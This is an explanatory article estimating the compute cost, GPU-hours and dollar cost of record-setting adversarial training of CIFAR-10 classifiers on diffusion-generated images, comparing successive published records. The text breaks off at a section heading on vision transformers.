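# The compute cost and reproducibility of record-setting adversarial training on generated images

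## What are these training recipes, and why do they use millions of generated images?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. At each training step, a program slightly alters each image in the way most likely to make the network misclassify it, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered image. Researchers mostly compare methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifiers with the best published scores also learned from tens or hundreds of millions of images generated by diffusion models, which are neural networks that produce pictures by removing noise step by step. Training on this scale can occupy data-centre hardware for weeks, which can make the results expensive to reproduce.

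### Adversarial examples and training against them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and for every network they studied, they found changes that people could hardly see. One network recognised a series of photographs correctly but labelled the altered version of each "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

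Their search solved a separate optimisation problem for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs much less computation. The method computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction.

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, called a threat model. The usual one for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker know the network completely and change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, written as an l-infinity limit of ε = 8/255. A change that small should not alter the picture's true class.

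Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned defence into a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

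Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step several times:

$$x_k = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{k-1}, y))\big)$$

Each pixel starts at a random value within ε of its original value. Each step then moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the clip operation returns any pixel that has left this range to the nearest limit.

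Most of the compute in adversarial training goes into this loop. Each PGD step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is about as much work as a full step of ordinary training. With ten PGD steps plus the weight update, adversarial training does about eleven times as much work per image as ordinary training. The attack also has to start from scratch each time an image comes up, because the weights have changed since.

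Robustness also requires larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity could assign every image to the same class when trained against PGD. With adversarial training, their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that price adjustable. Their loss, TRADES, has two parts:

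$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the cross-entropy CE, is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the network's predicted probabilities shift when an attacker replaces x with x′ (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They report that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, which agrees with the count of passes above.

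### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is always an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two of them. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Part of the cause was the way people ran PGD. A badly chosen step size weakens the attack, and when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

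Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

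The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) also uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves, exclude defences that mainly obstruct the attack, such as networks with random components or zero gradients, and mark entries that used extra data. Unless another attack is named, the robust accuracies below are AutoAttack scores at 8/255.

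### Why 50,000 images are too few

A network that must resist attack needs more training examples than one that only has to classify clean images correctly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple case in which two classes of points form two round clouds in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an accurate ordinary classifier there, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. Photographs are not round clouds and the theorem leaves constants open, so 55 is not a forecast, but the direction matches practice. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly under PGD attack.

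Longer training makes this worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a network's error on test images under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even as performance on the training images kept improving. They called this effect robust overfitting. Ordinary networks rarely behave this way, and people usually train them for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none clearly beat the simplest, stopping early, with the partial exception of a method that added more images.

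Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how much extra images reduce the problem. They trained the same mid-sized classifier, WRN-28-10, for the same length of time and varied only the number of generated images available. WRN-28-10 is a "wide residual network" with 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters.

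| Generated images available | Best epoch, of 400 | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the model's performance peaked a quarter of the way through training and then declined, but with half a million or more, it peaked at the end.

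The extra images could in principle be real, and earlier work took them from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a model that scored 65.87% with such images and 57.14% without them. These figures come from AutoAttack combined with one further attack, which can lower a score slightly. But the collection's maintainers withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many other problems have no similar collection of extra images.

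It is less obvious why generated images should help, since the generator was trained on only the same 50,000 photographs and has no new information about cats or trucks. Gowal and colleagues argued that extra training images must be diverse and must also complement the real ones. Flipped or cropped copies don't complement the originals because they are too similar to them. To test the idea, they used a very crude generator, fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the pixels of each class and drawing blurry samples from it. Training on a mix of 80% real images and 20% blurry samples raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%, so even unrealistic images helped slightly. With images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, they reached 66.10%.

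Generated images improve robustness more when they are closer to real ones. When Wang and colleagues cut the generation process short, the images' Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far they are from real images, rose from 1.8 to 35.5, and the robust accuracy of the classifier trained on them fell from 63.35% to 57.78%.

### The recipe of Wang and colleagues

The best model of Wang and colleagues shows how the pieces fit together. Their images came from EDM, the diffusion model of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Wang and colleagues did not have to train it, because Karras and colleagues had published a version trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It is class-conditional: the user asks for a cat and gets a cat, so every generated image arrives with its label. (Gowal and colleagues, whose generator took no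 such requests, had a separate classifier guess the labels.)

EDM starts with pure noise and removes it over a set number of steps. Wang and colleagues tried 5 to 40 steps and got both the best FID and the most robust classifier at 20. Each step runs the diffusion network twice, once to make a provisional move and once to correct it, except the last, which runs it once. Generating an image in 20 steps therefore takes 39 network evaluations. They generated 50 million images this way before training began and kept all of them.

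The classifier was a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Each training batch held 1,024 images, with two real images for every eight generated. Every image went through ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. Four such steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, so the attack had steps left to adjust the perturbation. Training then updated the weights using the TRADES loss with β = 5, the value that had given the highest robust accuracy in trials on the smaller network.

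Wang and colleagues kept a running average of the model's weights during training, with a decay rate of 0.995, so each new set of weights contributes half a percent to the updated average. This averaging smooths out fluctuations between individual updates. They also held back 1,024 real images, tested the model on adversarially perturbed versions of them after every epoch, and kept the checkpoint that performed best on them.

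Training ran for 2,000 epochs, which would take about two weeks on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs at the reported pace. The trained model classified 93.25% of clean test images and 70.69% of attacked ones correctly. The best earlier model without outside data classified 66.11% of attacked images correctly.

An epoch normally means one pass through all the training data, which would be enormous with 50 million images. Wang and colleagues instead fixed it at 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, regardless of the number of generated images. Their 2,000 epochs therefore total 100 million images, counting repeats. Assuming even sampling within each set, the network was trained on each real image an estimated 400 times and each generated image about 1.6 times on average.

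A larger pool does not by itself lengthen training, and a short run cannot use all of a very large one. The 400-epoch runs in the table above each drew about 14 million generated images, if 70% of every batch was generated, as in the default setting for those experiments. They would have missed most of a 50-million-image pool. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening of the gains beyond 500,000 images to the smaller network's limited capacity. That may well be right, but the short runs are enough to explain the flattening between the largest pools.

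A large pool of generated images makes longer training worthwhile. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the WRN-28-10's final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs slightly lowered final robust accuracy, to under 45%. A large pool therefore has a large indirect effect on the compute budget, because it gives groups a reason to train for more epochs.

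The compute needed for such a run depends on the size of the classifier, the number of images it sees during training, and the work of generating images. Classifier size determines the computation in each pass, and the number of images seen determines the number of passes. At 100 million images with ten attack steps each, the PGD loop alone takes a billion forward and backward passes. Generating 50 million images at 39 network evaluations each takes nearly two billion evaluations of the diffusion model before classifier training begins.

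## What does one record run cost, from the first generated image to the final weights?

The WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained to 70.69% robust accuracy took about 3,100 A100-hours to produce, where an A100-hour is one Nvidia A100 GPU running for one hour. Training the classifier took about six-sevenths of that, and generating the 50 million images took the rest. Running the two jobs one after the other on eight A100s would take 16 days. These totals are estimates based on the minutes per epoch and the hours per 5 million images that Wang and colleagues published.

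### Why a training step costs nine times the usual amount

The natural unit for this count is the forward pass. Other parts of training cost roughly a whole number of forward passes.

A backward pass normally takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. At each layer, the program computes how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which the optimiser needs, and on the layer's input, which the preceding layer's calculation needs. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. Ordinary training therefore takes about as much arithmetic per image as three forward passes.

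An attack step takes less compute than a training step because the attacker changes only the pixels. The program can therefore skip the gradients for the weights, so the backward pass takes as much compute as one forward pass instead of two. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this accounting to break down the compute for a full training step in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used the same attack and loss as Wang and colleagues and measured the total with an operation counter in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

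| Part of one training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the clean image, which the attack tries to move away from | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and the attacked image, for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both predictions, with weight gradients | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

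Adversarial training takes nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training. Counting every attack step as a full training step would give a factor of eleven, which is slightly too high. The factor of nine assumes that the program skips the weight gradients during the attack. A program that computes them at every attack step and discards them uses the equivalent of three forward passes per step, which raises the total to 37 passes. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their program computes its prediction for the clean image twice and could save a pass by reusing the result.

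### From forward passes to a FLOP count

To compare runs of different sizes, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), with a multiplication and an addition counting as two. For the Wide ResNets in their study, Bartoldson and colleagues found a simple rule:

$$\text{training FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters in the classifier, and D is the number of images it trains on, counting repeats. The rule was never more than 1% off in over 9,000 observations across 233 combinations of model and dataset.

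The equivalent rule for language models is 6ND, with D counted in tokens (word fragments), so 7822 looks strangely large. Most of the difference comes from convolution. A language model uses each weight about once per token, while a convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in the image. A Wide ResNet has three stages of equal depth, which work on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before it and so about four times as many weights. The average weight is therefore applied at

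$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{1 + 4 + 16} \approx 146$$

positions. With two operations at each position and 27 forward passes per image, this gives about 7,900 FLOPs per parameter per image, 1% above the published constant. The derivation also explains why one constant works for both small and large Wide ResNets, since depth and width cancel out. It would not carry over to a different kind of network, or to larger images.

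For the WRN-70-16, with its 267 million parameters and 100 million training images, the rule gives

$$7822 \times (2.67 \times 10^{8}) \times (1.0 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20}$$

This is a lot of compute for a classifier of thumbnail-sized pictures but little for a language model. Bartoldson and colleagues use the 6ND rule to estimate that training a Llama model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, or 190 times as much.

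The rule covers only the training steps. It leaves out image generation and validation, and image generation requires much more computation than validation. Wang and colleagues validated the model after every epoch on 1,024 held-out images, using 40 PGD steps. This takes about 81 forward passes per image, or 83,000 in all, compared with 1.35 million for the epoch's training, so validation adds an estimated 6% to the training computation.

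### How long the training took

A FLOP count does not give the running time, because no program uses all of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. Wang and colleagues reported the average time per epoch for both of their networks. The table below applies these times to each network's best run, using Nvidia's rated A100 peak of 156 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for TF32, a reduced-precision number format that speeds up matrix arithmetic.

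| | WRN-70-16 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 267 million | 36 million |
| Epochs | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| GPUs | 8 A100s | 4 A100s |
| Time per epoch | 9.93 minutes | 3.45 minutes |
| Total running time | 331 hours | 138 hours |
| A100-hours | 2,648 | 552 |
| Training FLOPs | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Average speed per GPU | 22 teraflops | 17 teraflops |
| Share of TF32 peak | 14% | 11% |
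| Robust accuracy | 70.69% | 67.31% |

The larger network needed 6.2 times as much arithmetic as the smaller one but only 4.8 times as many A100-hours, because it used each GPU more efficiently. Even so, it reached just 14% of the GPU's peak throughput.

It isn't clear why the speed was so low. The average of 22 teraflops is slightly above 19.5, the A100's rated limit for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the program probably used TF32 for at least some of the work. Communication between the GPUs is unlikely to be the cause. They need to exchange about a gigabyte of gradients only once per batch, which takes little time compared with the roughly 12 seconds that a batch of 1,024 images took at the reported pace. My best guess is that the program itself was inefficient, but whatever the reason, a faster implementation of the same recipe seems possible.

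The epoch times may exclude validation, which would add as much as 160 A100-hours to the larger run. Ordinary training of the same network on the same 100 million images would take about 290 A100-hours, a ninth of the time adversarial training takes.

### Batch size, memory and training on a single GPU

Wang and colleagues set the batch size according to the size of the network and the number of GPUs they had. They trained the WRN-28-10 on four GPUs with batches of 2,048 images, or 512 per GPU, and the WRN-70-16 on eight GPUs with batches of 1,024, or 128 per GPU.

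Memory seems to explain both numbers. The GPU has to keep every layer's intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Assuming 32-bit numbers and three stored arrays per convolution, this takes roughly 120 megabytes per image for the WRN-70-16 and about 28 for the WRN-28-10. The TRADES loss doubles this because the clean and attacked versions of each image must be in memory together. The estimated total is 31 gigabytes per GPU for the large network and 28 for the small one, before counting the weights and the optimiser's data. The GPUs for the WRN-28-10 had 40 gigabytes each. If the eight GPUs for the WRN-70-16 were the same model, a doubled batch would not have fit in memory for either network.

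Wang and colleagues tested whether a large batch improves the result or is just convenient. They trained the WRN-28-10 with 5 million generated images for 400 epochs, using the same initial learning rate in every run. The number of weight updates in the table follows from the batch size.

| Batch size | Weight updates | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 156,000 | 91.12% | 63.90% |
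| 256 | 78,000 | 91.15% | 64.72% |
| 512 | 39,000 | 91.81% | 65.21% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 91.90% | 65.29% |
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 91.98% | 65.50% |

The largest batch did best, although it allowed the fewest updates. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 added 1.31 points, while increasing it from 512 to 2,048 added only 0.29. Five repeated runs in a similar setting varied by about 0.12 points, so the 0.29-point gain is not far above the noise.

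These figures need caution for two reasons. Researchers usually change the learning rate along with the batch size, and keeping it fixed may have put the small batches at a disadvantage. Also, the score of 65.21% at batch size 512 is about a point higher than the paper's other results for what looks like the same setting, and that gap is most of the effect under study. In those results, a WRN-28-10 trained with 5 million generated images for 400 epochs at that batch size scored 64.05% or 64.25%, depending on the share of real images. The trend within the table may still be right, and Bartoldson and colleagues found similar values in their own search, using 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger ones. Earlier researchers had found 128 to be the best choice without generated images.

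A team with fewer GPUs can still use a large batch through gradient accumulation. The program splits the batch into smaller parts, computes the gradients for one part at a time, adds them up and then updates the weights once. Because the loss is an average over images, the sum equals the gradient for the whole batch, apart from rounding. This reduces memory use but not the amount of computation, so one GPU doing the work of eight takes about eight times as long.

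Gradient accumulation cannot reproduce batch normalisation over the full batch. Wide ResNets contain layers that rescale each channel by its mean and variance across the images that the GPU is processing together. With smaller groups, these statistics are noisier, and the prediction for an image depends more on which other images are in its group. Karras and colleagues state that accumulation gives the same results when training EDM, but their diffusion network normalises each image separately, so it does not have this problem.

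For the WRN-70-16, the difference may be small in practice. By default, PyTorch computes the statistics separately on each GPU, so the original run probably normalised over 128 images at a time rather than 1,024. A single 40-gigabyte GPU could nearly reproduce that calculation by processing eight groups of 128. A 24-gigabyte GPU has room for groups of about 64, by the memory estimate above, but it might manage 128 by recomputing intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them. If only the final weight update needs this recomputation, a training step takes as much compute as 29 forward passes instead of 27.

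Time is the bigger obstacle. On one A100, the WRN-70-16 run would take 2,648 hours, or 110 days, and generating the images would add another 18 days. The WRN-28-10 run would take 23 days.

### Generating the 50 million images

Wang and colleagues needed 10.92 hours on four A100s to generate 5 million class-conditional images with EDM at 20 steps. At that rate, 50 million images take about 437 A100-hours. The images do not depend on one another, so any number of GPUs can share the work. Eight A100s would finish in about 55 hours.

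Running the diffusion network takes up nearly all of this time. The same job took 2.59 hours with 5 steps (9 network evaluations per image) and 22.03 hours with 40 steps (79 evaluations). Each evaluation per image adds about 0.28 hours to the job in all three cases, so the time for other step counts is easy to predict.

Timings published by two other groups provide a check, both for EDM-style sampling with 18 steps, or 35 evaluations. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives 25 to 30 minutes for 50,000 images on one A100. Scaled up to 50 million images and 39 evaluations, this is 460 to 560 A100-hours, somewhat above the figure from Wang and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, measured 0.06 seconds per image on an A4500, a workstation GPU. The full set would take about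 930 hours on that card, roughly twice as long as on an A100. Their sampling used only 4 gigabytes of memory, so generating the images does not require data-centre hardware.

In a comparison of sampling methods, Wang and colleagues report a time that seems to contradict these figures, only 3.62 hours for 5 million images at 20 steps, a third of the time above. The images in that test came from an older diffusion model, whose network has slightly more parameters than EDM's (62 million against about 56 million) but only half as many channels at the full 32×32 resolution, where convolutions take the most compute. A rough count of channels suggests that EDM does a little over twice as much arithmetic per evaluation. That would account for most of the gap, and differences in hardware or settings could explain the rest. The older model's images were worse, with an FID of 2.98, and a classifier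 trained on them reached 61.46%. Images from EDM's own unconditional model had an FID of 1.96 and gave 62.45%.

For their experiments with 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier recognised most confidently. They did not filter the larger sets. Filtering a final set of 50 million the same way would have meant generating 250 million images, which would have taken about 2,200 A100-hours, nearly as many as training the WRN-70-16.

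Even without a filter, some images probably went unused. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the original program drew training images at random with replacement, so it could pick the same image again before it had used all the others. The record run made about 80 million draws from a pool of 50 million images. About 20% of the pool (e^(−1.6)) would never have been drawn. Those 10 million images took almost 90 A100-hours to generate.

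Storage is a small part of the cost. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes, so 50 million of them take 154 gigabytes. They fit easily on one disk, though a program that loads them all at once needs a server with plenty of main memory. The final weights take about 1 gigabyte.

The sampling total also leaves out the training of EDM, which Karras and colleagues had already done. They needed about two days on eight V100s, the generation of Nvidia GPU before the A100, or 384 V100-hours. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* reports about one day on eight A100s for a similar model, or 192 A100-hours. Training the generator therefore takes less than half as much compute as drawing 50 million images from it, because it needs fewer network evaluations. Training on 200 million images at three forward passes each comes to 600 million passes, compared with nearly 2 billion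 for sampling. A group that works on another dataset usually has to train its own generator, as Wang and colleagues did for CIFAR-100 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

### What the same images would have cost with DDPM

Gowal and colleagues set the earlier record of 66.11% using 100 million images from DDPM. DDPM removes noise in 1,000 small steps, with one network evaluation per step, and adds a little fresh noise after almost every step. EDM's sampler needs only 39 evaluations because it takes much longer steps. It follows a smooth path from the initial noise to the image, adding no noise along the way, and the correction at each step makes the longer steps possible.

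The sampling method matters even when the network stays the same. Wang and colleagues first sampled from the older diffusion model mentioned above with a simple method that uses one evaluation per step. Generating 5 million images took 3.75 hours and gave an FID of 10.06. With EDM's sampler and settings, it took 3.62 hours and the FID fell to 2.98. Robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%.

There are two ways to estimate the cost of 100 million DDPM images. If one evaluation costs the same as in EDM, the answer is

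$$437 \times 2 \times \frac{1000}{39} \approx 22{,}400 \text{ A100-hours.}$$

This estimate is probably too high, because DDPM's network is smaller, with 35.7 million parameters. A direct measurement avoids that assumption. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel report that sampling 256 images took 17 seconds on a TPU v3-8, a Google machine they describe as similar to eight V100s. At that speed, 100 million images take the whole machine 1,845 hours, or 77 days. If it equals exactly eight V100s, that is about 14,800 V100-hours. The A100 is faster than the V100, so the true figure is likely to be below 15,000 A100-hours, but it could still be several times the 2,650 needed to train a WRN-70-16.

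All this assumes that Gowal and colleagues ran all 1,000 steps, and the quality of their images suggests that they did. They sampled from a publicly available DDPM model and measured an FID of 3.15, almost identical to the original DDPM's 3.17. Using fewer steps would normally have made the score worse.

A shorter schedule was possible by then. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), Nichol and Dhariwal trained modified models with 4,000 steps and found that sampling with only 100 gave a nearly optimal FID. Cutting the steps from 1,000 to 100 would lower the estimates above to between 1,500 V100-hours and 2,200 A100-hours. But their models had a different training objective, so the result does not show that the original DDPM would have done as well with 100 steps.

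Moving from DDPM to EDM reduced the number of network evaluations needed to generate the same number of images by a factor of about 26. GPU time fell by less, because each evaluation of EDM's larger network takes more GPU time. With EDM, generating the data became the smaller part of the total compute.

### The bill in dollars

Cloud prices for an A100 vary several-fold between providers and types of contract, so the table assumes a rate of $2 per A100-hour. A group that owns its GPUs mainly pays for electricity after buying them. At the A100's rated 400 watts, the run would use about 1,200 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

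The lower part of the table lists compute used outside the run, including the final AutoAttack test. In that test, Square Attack alone makes up to 5,000 queries for each of the roughly 7,070 images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack. This takes about 35 million forward passes, or about 35 A100-hours at the speed of the training run.

Experiments to find the recipe took far more compute than the test. Wang and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 dozens of times to compare numbers of epochs, numbers of generated images, batch sizes, sampling steps and other settings. The CIFAR-10 runs among these add up to about 36,000 epochs, or about 8,300 A100-hours at the reported pace, three times the compute used to train the record model. They write that they did not have the resources to repeat every experiment to measure its variation. Training the WRN-70-16 five times would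 have taken about 13,000 A100-hours.

| Item | A100-hours | Cost at $2 per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 50 million images with EDM | 437 | $870 |
| Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs | 2,648 | $5,300 |
| **The record run** | **3,085** | **$6,170** |
| Validation, if the epoch times exclude it | up to 160 | up to $320 |
| AutoAttack test of the final model | 35 or more | $70 or more |
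| Training a diffusion model, if no published one exists | about 190 | $380 |
| Experiments on the WRN-28-10 to choose the settings | about 8,300 | $16,600 |

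## How has the cost grown from one record to the next?

Between March 2021 and early 2025, the training compute of a record run grew about 25-fold, from 8.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, while robust accuracy rose from 64.25% to 74.97%. Nearly half of the accuracy gain came from two runs in 2023 that used roughly the same training compute as the second record of 2021. The compute used to generate the images jumped about a hundredfold within 2021, then fell sharply.

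These figures cover classifiers trained without outside photographs. The FLOP counts are estimates that assume 7,822 FLOPs per parameter per image seen, except for the one network that needs a different rule. The accuracies were measured under AutoAttack alone. The 2021 papers add another attack, so they report scores up to 0.06 points lower.

### From 1 million generated images to 100 million

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a WRN-70-16 at DeepMind on 1 million images from DDPM. The model trained for 800 epochs, or 40 million images seen, in batches of 1,024 with three real images for every seven generated ones. It reached 64.25%, compared with 57.20% for the best earlier model. Part of the gain came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and adds almost no computation. CutMix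 without generated images gave 60.07%, and generated images without CutMix gave 63.62%.

Making the network deeper helped little. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WRN-106-16, which has about 416 million parameters, estimated from how much each extra block adds to other networks of that width. It scored 64.64%, only 0.39 points higher than the WRN-70-16, and needed 56% more compute if it trained for as long. The comparisons below start from the WRN-70-16 because the next two record models have the same design.

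Gowal and colleagues, the same six researchers, set the next record by raising the number of DDPM images from 1 million to 100 million and the length of training from 800 to 2,000 epochs. Training compute rose 2.5-fold, to 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and robust accuracy rose by 1.86 points, to 66.11%. They did not use CutMix, so the effect of the extra images and longer training is better measured against the earlier result without CutMix, 63.62%, which gives a gain of 2.49 points.

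Image generation grew far more than training, from about 150 V100-hours to about 14,800 at DDPM's published sampling speed.

The model still did not top the overall leaderboard, because Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached 66.58% with 500,000 real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images.

### A training time that looks too good

Gowal and colleagues reported that a 400-epoch run on 32 cores of the TPU v3, an older generation of Google's machine-learning chip, took 2.5 hours for a WRN-28-10 and 6 hours for a WRN-70-16. The WRN-70-16 time is hard to believe. At that pace, the 2,000-epoch record run would have taken 30 hours. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so this comes to 480 chip-hours, less than a fifth of the 2,648 A100-hours that Wang and colleagues needed for the same amount of arithmetic.

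A time of six hours would mean that each core ran at 60 teraflops. Google rates the chip at 123 teraflops, or 61.5 per core, so the program would have run at 98% of peak. Training programs don't normally come close to that, because moving data takes time and some operations, such as normalisation, cannot use the chip's matrix units. The smaller network ran at only 20 teraflops per core, or 32% of peak.

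Some of that difference may be real. Larger networks usually run more efficiently, and the WRN-70-16 has 256, 512 or 1,024 channels per layer, which fit the TPU's 128-by-128 matrix units better than the 160 and 320 channels in much of the WRN-28-10. A threefold difference still seems too large. The larger network may have run on more than 32 cores, or the researchers may have meant 32 chips, in which case it would have run at a believable 49% of peak. At half of peak speed, the record run would have taken about 940 chip-hours, which is a safer estimate than 480.

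Rebuffi and colleagues did not name the hardware they used for the earlier record. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a conference paper that grew out of the same work, reports that a 400-epoch run of the WRN-28-10 took 2.5 hours on 32 TPU v3 cores. Both 2021 records were therefore probably set on the same kind of machine.

### Two records with no clear increase in training compute

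The WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues processed 100 million images in batches of 1,024, as the model of Gowal and colleagues had, so its training also took 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Robust accuracy rose by 4.58 points to 70.69%. Wang and colleagues generated half as many images, and EDM needed only 437 A100-hours to make them, so the new record took much less compute overall.

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept this recipe and changed the network. Its "Ra" ("robust architecture") version of the WRN-70-16 has the same 267 million parameters but a different balance of depth and width, with less capacity in the last stage. It also has a wider first layer and adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks, small sub-networks that rescale each channel according to the content of the whole image. The model reached 71.07%.

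Peng and colleagues do not name their hardware. The FLOP rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁰ for their run too, but that is probably too low. The rule assumes three stages of equal depth, and moving weights to an earlier stage, where the grid is larger, increases the compute without changing the parameter count.

The gain of 0.38 points is small enough that it could be due to variation between training runs. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten copies of a WRN-28-10 with each of two recipes, and the scores varied by ±0.39 points with one and ±0.24 with the other. Peng and colleagues report a single score for their largest run.

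Their smaller runs are stronger evidence that the design helps. With 1 million generated images and 400 epochs, the design added 3.45 points to a WRN-28-10 and 1.31 points to a WRN-70-16. But their unmodified WRN-28-10 scored 61.66%, while Wang and colleagues had reached 63.35% in what looks like the same setting. A weak baseline may therefore account for part of the 3.45-point gain.

### Seven times the training compute

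Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained a deeper network for much longer. Their WRN-94-16 has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images, or 10,000 epochs, in batches of 2,048:

$$7822 \times (3.66 \times 10^{8}) \times (5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs}$$

That is 6.9 times the training compute of Wang and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose to 73.71%.

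Bartoldson and colleagues do not name their training hardware either. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, the run would take about 18,000 A100-hours, which is $36,000 at $2 an hour, or three months on eight A100s. The actual cost could have been much lower, because that speed was only 14% of the GPU's maximum.

The 300 million generated images came in equal parts from EDM, PFGM++ (a relative of diffusion models) and a generator that used discriminator guidance, in which a second network steers the sampling towards more realistic images. With one real image for every seven generated ones, the classifier trained on each generated image an estimated 1.5 times and each real one about 1,250 times. If all three generators ran at EDM's speed, generating the images took about 2,600 A100-hours. The true figure is probably higher because discriminator guidance adds work at each step. Generation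 and training together come to more than 20,000 A100-hours.

### A vision transformer

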